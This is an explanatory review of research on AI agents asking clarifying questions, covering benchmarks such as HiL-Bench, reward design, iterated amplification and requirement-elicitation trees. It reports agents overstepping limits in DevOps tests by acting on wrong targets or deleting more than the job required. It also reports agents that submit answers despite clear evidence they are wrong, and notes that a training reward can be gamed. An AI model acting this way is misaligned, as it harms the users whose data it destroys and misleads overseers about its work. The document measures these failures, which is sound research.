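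The Scale AI researchers tested how much it matters that a model can inspect its environment by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with and without that access. The model asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and its documentation, but 11% when it had only the task description and the ability to ask questions. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements often appeared in the request.

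This test covered one model on one kind of task, and the simulated person answered only specific questions. A real manager might respond usefully to "Is there anything I should know before I start?" Still, the size of the drop suggests that a system that asks only at the start of a conversation, as CLAIM does, will miss many gaps in this kind of work.

### How HiL-Bench scores asking

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database commands. Annotators took tasks that leading models could already do with complete instructions and introduced 1,131 gaps, an average of 3.8 per task. An agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it.

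The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". According to human annotators' labels, 97% of the questions that Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

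The tool is less helpful than most people would be. It rejects very broad questions, and if a question covers two gaps, it fills only one. It could well treat "How do you decide which customers to remove?" as irrelevant, although a manager might answer with the whole rule.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall $R$ is the share of the planted gaps that it resolves by asking:

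$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks three questions, two of which each resolve a gap. Precision is 67%, recall is 50%, and the score is 57%. This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. In the researchers' example, an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps. Recall is 80%, precision is 8%, and the score is $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.8 / 0.88$, or 14.5%.

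Ask-F1 measures whether an agent notices gaps in its information and asks about them precisely, but not whether its questions were worth asking. An agent gets as much credit for finding out how the manager wants a list sorted as for finding out that unpaid invoices must be kept, and a wasted question lowers its score equally whether the manager is idle or in a meeting.

### Results for earlier and newer models

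The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information and then with ask_human, followed by its scores for asking:

| Tasks and model | Full information | Option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
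| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The number of solved tasks fell partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. An agent that has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, finds all four only 14% of the time. But recall was also low. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task on average, although a typical task had nearly four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most of them didn't identify a real gap. Software tasks were harder for every model. The researchers think this is because a model can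 use general programming practice to make a plausible guess about almost anything, whereas an unexplained business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

Some agents had evidence of a problem but did not ask about it. GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation said the column did not exist in the production database. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, despite being able to ask. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its final answer was wrong. A model can therefore notice a gap and still fail to act on it.

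Newer models do much better. On the public HiL-Bench leaderboard on 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, Grok 4.7 scored 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. The margins of error are four to five points, so the top three are effectively tied. These figures appear to be percentages of tasks solved within three attempts, but they don't all match the original results. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 38.3 on the leaderboard but solved 24% of tasks in the paper, so comparisons are safest within the leaderboard.

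The best scores are now in the range that earlier models reached with full information. Unless the newer models are much better at guessing, they must be finding every gap in most of the tasks. Unlike Ask-F1, the percentage of solved tasks doesn't reflect how many unnecessary questions they ask. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

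### Training a model to notice gaps

The researchers also trained the model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the components of Ask-F1. Each question that targeted a planted gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of the gaps it had found. For example, if a task had four gaps and the model asked three questions that each found a different gap and two that were irrelevant or repeated, it earned $0.9 - 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45$.

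This reward encourages a model to ask fairly often. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.55 and one that doesn't subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. The reward still discourages asking about everything, since the agent that resolved four of five gaps with 50 questions would score −2.6.

One version of the model trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. Both improved in precision, recall and tasks solved on 30 new tasks of the kind they had trained on, and improved by a smaller amount on the other kind. HiL-Bench gives the sizes of these gains only in a chart.

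The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than learning rules for one kind of task. Its improvement on both kinds of task supports this. But every task contained at least three gaps, so the model could have improved partly by learning that tasks with an ask_human tool usually need several questions. Testing it on tasks with no missing information, where it should ask nothing, would help to distinguish these explanations. The same simulated person also answered questions in training and testing, so the model may have learned to phrase questions in a way that this respondent accepts.

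### The effect of the software around the model

The same model can ask for missing information often in one program and rarely in another, because the program determines which instructions and tools the model sees. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four programs on 48 tasks, each with one complete and six incomplete versions. Across the incomplete versions, the rate at which agents asked for information varied more between programs than between models. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw.

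Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that whether an agent asks depends mainly on the model. In their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. The two studies probably disagree because they tested different systems. One program that asks unusually often accounts for most of the variation in the first study, and one model that almost never asks accounts for much of it in the second. Someone choosing an agent would have to test the particular combination of model and program, because the same change of program can help one model and hurt another. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success rate of one DeepSeek model by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

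Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' tests, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run, they calculated

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

where $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, and $F$ is the same agent's success rate on that task with full instructions. Suppose an agent fails all three runs of a task, asks in one of them, and succeeds 60% of the time with full instructions. Its estimated success rate with answers is 20%.

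| Gap | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

If someone had answered their questions, agents would have done better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, because a missing goal prompted many more useful questions. A large gap in the instructions can therefore be less harmful than a small one when a person is available to answer. When constraints were missing, by contrast, the gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only around one run in 20, so answers could hardly have helped. All these estimates are optimistic because they assume that one request restores everything the instructions left out.

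### Searching instead of asking

Deep research agents, which run many web searches and write long reports with citations, might be expected to handle vague requests well. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested three of them: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu to find out what people leave out of their requests. They compared the first and last versions of 203 requests, and 176 of the last versions contained information that the first versions lacked. Of these 176, 45% added the scope of the question (such as a period or place), 37% added technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from three existing sets of research questions. In one question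 about bleeding in the brain, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers".

They sorted each agent's behaviour into three categories:

- Ask: the agent asks the user to clarify the request instead of answering.
- Assume: the agent recognises that the request is unclear, states an assumption and answers on that basis.
- Unaware: the agent answers with no sign of having noticed a gap.

"Unaware" was the most common category for all three agents. When agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and went on. The instructions didn't warn them that requests might be incomplete, and people generally don't give that warning when they use these products either.

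When the question lacked its scope or technical terms, the reports covered significantly less of what the original question called for in most of the tests. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as they did with the original question. A reader could therefore check every reference without noticing that the report answered a somewhat different question.

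More searching did not make up for the missing information. Reading more about pain relievers, for example, cannot establish which ones the user has in mind. When the researchers removed all three kinds of information at once, the agents moved between subtopics more often and retrieved more new documents, but followed up less on what they found. In most cases, more of their search terms came from neither the request nor the documents, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap from their training.

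Stating an assumption did not protect the answers either. In three of four comparisons, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may mainly notice gaps large enough to do serious damage. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, researchers would have to give agents the same incomplete request and assign some to ask, some to state an assumption and some to continue silently.

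### Information and permission

Suppose the manager confirms that "inactive" means customers with closed accounts. The agent now knows which customers the request covers, but not whether it may erase their records. The manager may expect it to archive them. The finance director may have the final say over anything with an unpaid invoice, and would then be the overseer for that part of the job. The manager's answer can even make the agent less likely to ask whether it may erase the records, because it removes the doubt that made the agent pause.

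The DevOps tests that Ji and colleagues published in July 2026 measure two ways of overstepping. (DevOps is the work of building, releasing and running software.) An agent acts on the wrong target if it changes something other than the intended object, as when the shop's agent deletes customers from the wrong database. It exceeds the scope if it does something broader or more destructive than the job requires, such as deleting the right customers along with all their orders. The percentages below cover all runs, including those in which the agent took no action:

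| Agent software and model | Right action and nothing more | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 |

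DeepSeek-v4 did the most jobs correctly and also made the most errors, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would rank first if only finished jobs were counted.

Even when the instruction named one unique object, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, although some of those instructions were vague about the action. Agents exceeded the scope most often where a setting affects many systems at once. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for the other kinds of work.

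The agents also paid little attention to how much damage a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs involving a contained system and 64.0% of those involving a shared or live one. They asked more often when the target was described more vaguely, but Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked only slightly more often when the stakes were higher (47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%). Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something concrete to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas knowing that a task is dangerous doesn't help it identify a missing fact.

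This explanation also fits the missing constraints in AM-Bench, which left the agents with nothing specific to ask about. A developer can instead instruct an agent to ask before any irreversible step, whether or not it notices a gap. Ji and colleagues also recommend controls outside the model, which work even if the agent has no doubts, such as an operating system that blocks destructive commands until a person confirms them.

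### Published rules on when to ask

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave and ranks its principles by who can override them. The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this rule as a guideline, the lowest rank, which context alone can override.

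OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. Using context better should reduce questions, since a model that remembers the manager's definition from last month has less need to ask for it again.

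According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new Spec tells the model to cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can. The model should check with people if it expects that they might regret the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The Spec also warns against treating a prediction of what someone would eventually decide as if they had already decided it. In the shop, the model does not have the manager's approval for the deletion even if it confidently and correctly predicts that the manager would give it.

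The revision also moved the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions from root level, where only OpenAI can change it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The manager could therefore tell the agent not to worry about side effects, but a vague request to "remove inactive customers" would not override the principle.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, uses it in training, and gives it final authority over its other guidance. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

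With a ranked default, developers know what to expect and who can change it, and testers can check whether a model follows it. But the Spec's "when appropriate" and "as needed" leave the model to judge when to ask, so the Spec also depends on what the model learned in training. A document about character relies on that judgement more openly. It may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but overseers will find it harder to predict whether the model will ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and neither approach helps if the model doesn't notice that it lacks information.

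### Asking or proceeding on a stated assumption

When a model notices a gap, it can ask and wait, or it can state an assumption and continue. There are good reasons to continue. Most gaps are small, the overseer may be away for hours, and a draft is often easier to react to than an abstract question. Wen and colleagues collected conversations in which junior researchers often added details to their requests only after reading an answer. Some of these researchers might not have known what to specify if the agent had asked first.

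Asking is better than stating an assumption when a wrong assumption would do harm before anyone could correct it. A stated assumption protects the overseer only if they read it in time, and it may be one line in a long report. Stating an assumption also shifts work to the overseer, who has to find it, recognise that it is wrong and explain the correction.

The shop's payoffs show how much depends on whether the manager reads the message. The agent is 70% sure of the purchase rule, the right removal is worth 10, a wrong one loses 20, and asking lowers the result by 1. Asking is therefore worth 9. Suppose the agent instead announces its assumption, allows a short time for objections and then deletes. If the manager notices a wrong assumption in time with probability $r$, the expected result is

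$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times \left(10r - 20(1 - r)\right) = 1 + 9r$$

This is higher than 9 only if the manager would catch the mistake at least 89% of the time. If the agent can undo a wrong removal with a loss of 1, the expected result is $6.7 + 3.3r$, and the threshold falls to 70%. If the manager is also busy, so that asking lowers the result by 3 instead of 1, the threshold for the reversible deletion is only 9%, while for the permanent one it is still 67%. (These figures ignore the time it takes to read the announcement.)

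The agent can draw up one list of customers for each reading without asking anyone. Before it deletes anything, it can send the manager both lists and ask which one is right and whether to erase the records or archive them.

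## Breaking a task into parts to find the questions

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller parts that someone can decide or do separately, and it can help an agent find what to ask. An agent told to "remove inactive customers" may find nothing to ask if it treats the request as a single job. If it first lists what it has to settle, such as which customers to include, what "remove" means and what happens to unpaid invoices, it can turn each item into a question.

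Some of the resulting questions can go down to AI assistants, which do part of the work, and others can go up to the overseer. An assistant can answer "How many customers have bought nothing for 12 months?" because the answer is in the database. Only the manager, who is the overseer here, can say whether "inactive" includes people whose free trial has expired. In iterated amplification, a well-known proposal from alignment research, the questions go down to AI assistants.

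### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too large for one person to do or judge. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A snap judgement could be badly wrong, and finding out from experience would take about ten years. But a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. AI assistants answer these questions, splitting them further if necessary, and the person weighs the answers.

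Training a model this way involves four processes that run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question and puts a series of subquestions to the current model. After seeing the answers, the person answers the original question. The system records every step.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator works with copies of the current model to answer many more questions.
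4. The current model learns to give those final answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first the model's answers are random, so they don't help the person. The model then learns to answer questions the person can answer alone. With the model's help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. If all goes well, the model eventually gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of the person would give.

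OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person given a piece of a task can identify the smaller pieces that make it up. It also assumes that they can do very small pieces themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

The person must also know what a good answer is. No external score defines the goal, so the person expresses it only by choosing subquestions and combining the results. For the transit system, that includes deciding which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Iterated amplification therefore assumes that the overseer already has the task-specific information and will supply it while coordinating the assistants. A manager who asks an assistant "Which customers have closed their accounts?" has already defined "inactive". If the manager asks "Which customers are inactive?" instead,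 the assistant has the same problem as the original agent and needs to ask the manager what "inactive" means.

No person took part in the 2018 experiments, so they did not test these assumptions. A hand-written program did the splitting on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program for each problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. It is still unclear how well this carries over to messier work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as open questions which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do.

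Small pieces can also leave out too much. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on Christiano's approach, contrasts an overseer who can study a task for up to a day with one who sees only a few words at a time. The word limit is meant to keep out messages that could manipulate the overseer. But people often rely on knowledge that they can't spell out for each piece and can use only when they see the whole task.

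The essay also gives an example of a harmful split. Suppose a system divides "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The second part will pursue whatever values the first part estimates, even if the estimate is wrong. Neither part leaves room to go back to the user, which is also the weakness of two-stage reward learning.

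### What splitting saves

Suppose the shop's agent finds four decisions, each with three options:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which customers are inactive? | No purchase in 12 months, closed account, expired trial |
| What does "remove" mean? | Erase, archive, anonymise |
| What happens to unpaid invoices? | Keep, archive, send to the finance team |
| When should the job run? | Now, tonight, at the end of the month |

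If any option can go with any other, there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 81$ possible specifications. An agent that proposed complete specifications one at a time, and learned only whether each was right, would need about 41 proposals on average and 80 at worst. Asking about each decision separately takes four questions. Each answer removes two-thirds of the remaining possibilities, so the number falls from 81 to 27, 9, 3 and then 1. With ten such decisions there would be 59,049 specifications, but ten questions would be enough to identify the right one.

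A single open question could get all four answers, but only if the manager thought of all four decisions. The agent's list has the same weakness, because the agent won't ask about a decision that is missing from it. One remedy is to build the list from earlier projects. The system in *From Chat to Interview* (2026) uses existing requirements documents to build a tree of topics for a field. Each of the smallest items in the tree comes with a possible question, which begins "Do you need" if a document only mentions the topic, or is an open question about the remaining details if the document gives some.

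### When the decisions depend on each other

Four questions are enough in the shop example because the decisions are independent. If trial customers never received invoices, the question about unpaid invoices would be pointless whenever the manager meant expired trials, and there would be only 63 distinct specifications. The model could then skip the invoice question only if it asked for the definition first. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of dependence as a graph, with an arrow from one question to another if the second makes sense only after the user has answered the first. It uses the graph to generate example conversations for training a model to clarify research requests.

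The overseer's answer to one question can also depend on the answer to another. *CP-nets* (2011), which describes a way to represent such preferences, gives the example of a diner whose choice between red and white wine depends on the soup. Similarly, the manager may want to erase expired trials but archive closed accounts. If the agent begins with "Erase or archive?", the manager may say "erase" with trials in mind, and the agent may then apply that answer to closed accounts. The agent would need a separate answer for each kind of customer to learn the manager's full preferences, but it needs only the one that applies to this job. Two questions are still enough if the agent asks for the definition first and then asks, "Should I erase the closed accounts or archive them?"

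The task is harder when each answer is reasonable but the combination fails. Suppose the manager says to erase the customers and keep their unpaid invoices. But in this database, an invoice identifies the customer only by a link to the customer record, so once the agent erases that record, the invoice no longer shows who owes the money. The manager may not know how the database stores invoices, and neither of the agent's questions covered it.

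Limits on the total cause the same trouble. Suppose a customer orders a website with four features, each of which can be basic, standard or full and takes one, two or three days to build accordingly. The customer wants the site in eight days but chooses "full" for every feature, which would take 12. Of the 81 possible combinations, 31 take too long, but no question about a single feature can reveal whether the customer has chosen one of them. The agent has to ask a fifth question about which features to cut back.

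In OpenAI's account of iterated amplification, a person splits the defence of a computer network into parts to delegate, covering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. An agent that sends questions up to its overseer can also check how the parts interact by working out what the answers imply together, then asking about any conflict.

### A tree of closed questions

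In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues tested a system that splits a task into parts so that it can question the user. The user asks for a website in a sentence or two, and the system turns the request into a product requirements document, which describes what the site should do and is much easier to check than finished code.

A language model begins by drawing up a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and reliability), business rules and user experience. The system then works through the smallest topics one at a time:

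1. The model asks the user closed questions about the topic, usually to choose or rank options.
2. The user answers and says how confident they are, from 0 to 1. They can also reply "don't care" if the topic is outside their concern, or "don't know" if they don't understand it. The model's instructions are to skip the topic or change its approach after "don't care", and to explain more after "don't know".
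3. The model summarises what the user wants and adds this to a running record.
4. A model uses the record to add, remove or change the topics that are still to come.

Once no topics remain, another model call turns the record into the final document.

In one example, the user wants a Spanish-language news site for Peru and the rest of Latin America. The model asks which readers matter most, and the user ranks professionals above general readers and young activists, with a confidence of 0.8. When asked where to invest, the user picks data-driven journalism over investigations, expert analysis and regional comparisons. The system then deletes the "Market Analysis" topic from the tree, citing the user's preferences. This spares the user some questions, but neither answer was about market analysis. If the deletion was a mistake, the user would never see the questions that could have revealed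 it.

Zhou and colleagues based their 37 test cases on real websites. For each one, a language model wrote a requirements document, which served as what the user really wanted, and a short, vague request. DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert user who had the full document in mind. The score is the share of the true requirements that the system's document satisfied, according to another language model. The comparisons were a coding tool that asked nothing and a free-form dialogue without the tree:

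| Model | Method | Overall | Overview | Core functions | Non-functional | Business rules | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Codex, no dialogue | 0.481 | 0.595 | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5 | Free-form dialogue | 0.503 | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.544 | 0.512 | 0.444 |
| GPT-5 | Tree | 0.670 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, no dialogue | 0.597 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.589 | 0.511 |
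| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Free-form dialogue | 0.565 | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.524 | 0.587 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tree | 0.618 | 0.706 | 0.661 | 0.622 | 0.602 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI, no dialogue | 0.464 | 0.609 | 0.510 | 0.472 | 0.404 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Free-form dialogue | 0.359 | 0.618 | 0.448 | 0.369 | 0.336 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tree | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.487 | 0.447 |

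The tree had the best overall score with all three models. The paper's headline gain of 54% is over free-form dialogue with Gemini, the weakest result in the table. The gain over Gemini CLI, which asked no questions, was 19%. The gain over Claude Code was small, from 0.597 to 0.618, and Claude Code did slightly better on user experience.

Claude and Gemini did worse with free-form dialogue than with no dialogue, so letting a model ask questions was not enough to improve the document. Some of this difference may be because the free-form dialogues did not use the coding tools.

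The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. For GPT-5, the tree beats free-form dialogue by 0.167 overall, but by no more than 0.128 on any branch. If the five branches count equally, the gains over free-form dialogue are smaller than the headline gains, at 18% for GPT-5, 11% for Claude and 31% for Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately with GPT-5. On core functions, closed questions without the tree improved results by 4.7%. A version with the tree improved them by 11.7%, even though a smaller model, o4-mini, updated the tree. Carrying answers forward from one topic to the next seems to help more than making each question easy to answer.

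Better documents also led to better working websites. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, a language model judged that the sites satisfied 65.6% of the requirements with the tree, compared with 33.8% without any dialogue. Human judges also rated the sites from the tree higher.

There is much less evidence from real users. One non-expert worked through ten cases with the GPT-5 version, and the scores rose as they answered more questions. That person did not try the other methods, so the result doesn't show that the tree was better for them. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of human annotators on 272 questions. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. Where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 67.7% of the time.

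### Learning from "don't care"

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask the questions. In one version, the only reward came from the simulated user, and the model lost points based on how often the user replied "don't care". Another version also rewarded the model when its questions brought the record and the final document closer to the true requirements. The researchers call this an expert reward because it requires someone who can evaluate the result.

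They tested the models with the tools used in training (o4-mini to update the tree and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the document) and with GPT-5 doing both jobs:

| Training | Overall score with training tools | Overall score with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.527 | 0.616 |
| User reward only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and expert rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts is enough to improve the system, but the gains from that feedback alone are small. Another table in the paper gives the starting score as 0.532, which would cut the first gain by more than half. Training covered only the overview and core functions. On the other three branches, with the training tools, the user reward alone lowered the average from 0.500 to 0.487, while both rewards together raised it to 0.518. The "non-expert" during this training was also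 a language model.

The user reward also has a weakness, because a model can avoid "don't care" replies by asking about things that interest the user, whether or not the answers change anything. In the shop, the manager might happily discuss which customers matter most but reply "don't care" to a question about how the database links invoices to customers. That question might be badly worded for a manager, but its subject is important.

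The researchers warn that the running record may amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles firmly on the wrong goal. The tree makes this more likely because each summary influences later questions. An agent could reduce the risk by showing the user which topics it has removed and why, so the user can restore them.

### Free-form questions with newer models

A later study found clearer benefits from free-form dialogue. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, while the full requirements documents behind them averaged 193 requirements. A model could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before writing its own requirements document.

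The researchers gave each requirement 1 point if the document covered it, 0 if the document omitted it and −1 if the document contradicted it. The average score rose from 0.212 without questions to 0.494 with them. All six models improved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models Zhou and colleagues tested. The studies also differed in their tasks, simulated users and scoring, so better models may explain only part of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed tree, which might have helped further.

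Asking productive questions did not guarantee a good document. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of questions that clarified at least one requirement, at 33.4%, but its documents scored only 0.357. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 19.6%, yet wrote the best documents, which scored 0.727. It also wrote the best documents when it could not ask anything, so much of its lead probably came from guessing well and organising what it knew. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the simulated user, which may have made the answers easier for it to interpret.

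The user's behaviour often mattered as much as the choice of model. The average document score was 0.609 when the user gave precise answers, 0.433 when the user was vague and 0.439 when the user changed their mind. A tree that marks topics as finished could have particular trouble with users who change their minds. Zhou and colleagues' system, for example, is instructed to leave completed topics unchanged when it updates the tree.

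Better documents led to better software. Chen and colleagues had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol build the projects from the original request, from a document written without questions, and from a document written after questions:

| Kind of project | Original request | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
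| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

The middle column shows that splitting a request into explicit requirements helps even when nobody is available to answer questions. Splitting accounted for most of the improvement for games, but the user's answers contributed more for apps and websites.

### Questions before a formal specification

In *Eliciting Specifications* (October 2026), Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues tested decomposition on a task where software can check the result. The task is to turn an informal description of a program into a specification in Lean, a language for statements that a computer can verify. The specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must accept, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of its output.

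Claude Sonnet 4.6 first breaks each task into its purpose, assumptions, relevant concepts, evidence in the description, and open decisions. It then lists possible interpretations, asks up to three or up to ten questions, and writes a clearer description in ordinary language. A model translates this description into Lean. For comparison, the same model also translates the original description directly.

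The 189 tasks came from an existing benchmark. To pass, a specification had to compile, meaning that Lean accepted it as valid code, and then satisfy checks that it was neither too loose nor too strict. The table shows the percentage that passed:

| Model that wrote the Lean specification | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
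| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |

Scores rose with questions when GPT-5.6 or Gemini wrote the specification, but fell when Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. None of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest, 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6, has a 95% interval from zero to 12.7 points. With up to three questions, the GPT-5.6 version passed 24 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously passed.

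Allowing more questions did not raise the total for any model. The questioner often stopped early, asking about seven questions on average when it could ask ten. For GPT-5.6, the larger limit raised the pass rate on advanced tasks from 45.7% to 50.6% but lowered it on basic ones from 80.6% to 76.9%. It had the opposite effect for Sonnet 5, whose pass rate on advanced tasks was 39.5% with up to ten questions and 51.9% with none.

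The largest losses were in the postconditions. When Sonnet 4.6 worked from the clearer descriptions, more of its preconditions passed the completeness check, which tests for excessive strictness or looseness, but fewer of its postconditions passed either check. After up to three questions, 147 of its specifications compiled in Lean, down from 162 before, but the share of compiled specifications that passed rose from 70% to 74%. One likely explanation is that the answers added useful detail that the model then had trouble expressing in Lean.

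Some gains came from correcting errors. The original specification for the average of two whole numbers allowed 1 as the average of 1 and 0, although the result should round down to 0. The version written after the questions ruled this out. Other gains came from wording that the checker could handle more easily. The original specification for a program that finds the longest opening sequence shared by two lists failed no checks, but the checker could not decide some of them. After three questions, the model wrote a version that passed them all.

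In that example, the model asked how many conditions the postcondition should have, and the simulated developer listed all five. The developer, also played by Sonnet 4.6, had the correct specification and the test inputs. A real developer who needed help writing a specification probably couldn't answer that question. Allaham and colleagues also didn't compare these questions with generic ones, so the experiment can't show whether listing the open decisions produced better questions. Each pairing of models also had its own dialogues, so the results don't show which model makes the best use of the same answers.

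### Checking the answers together

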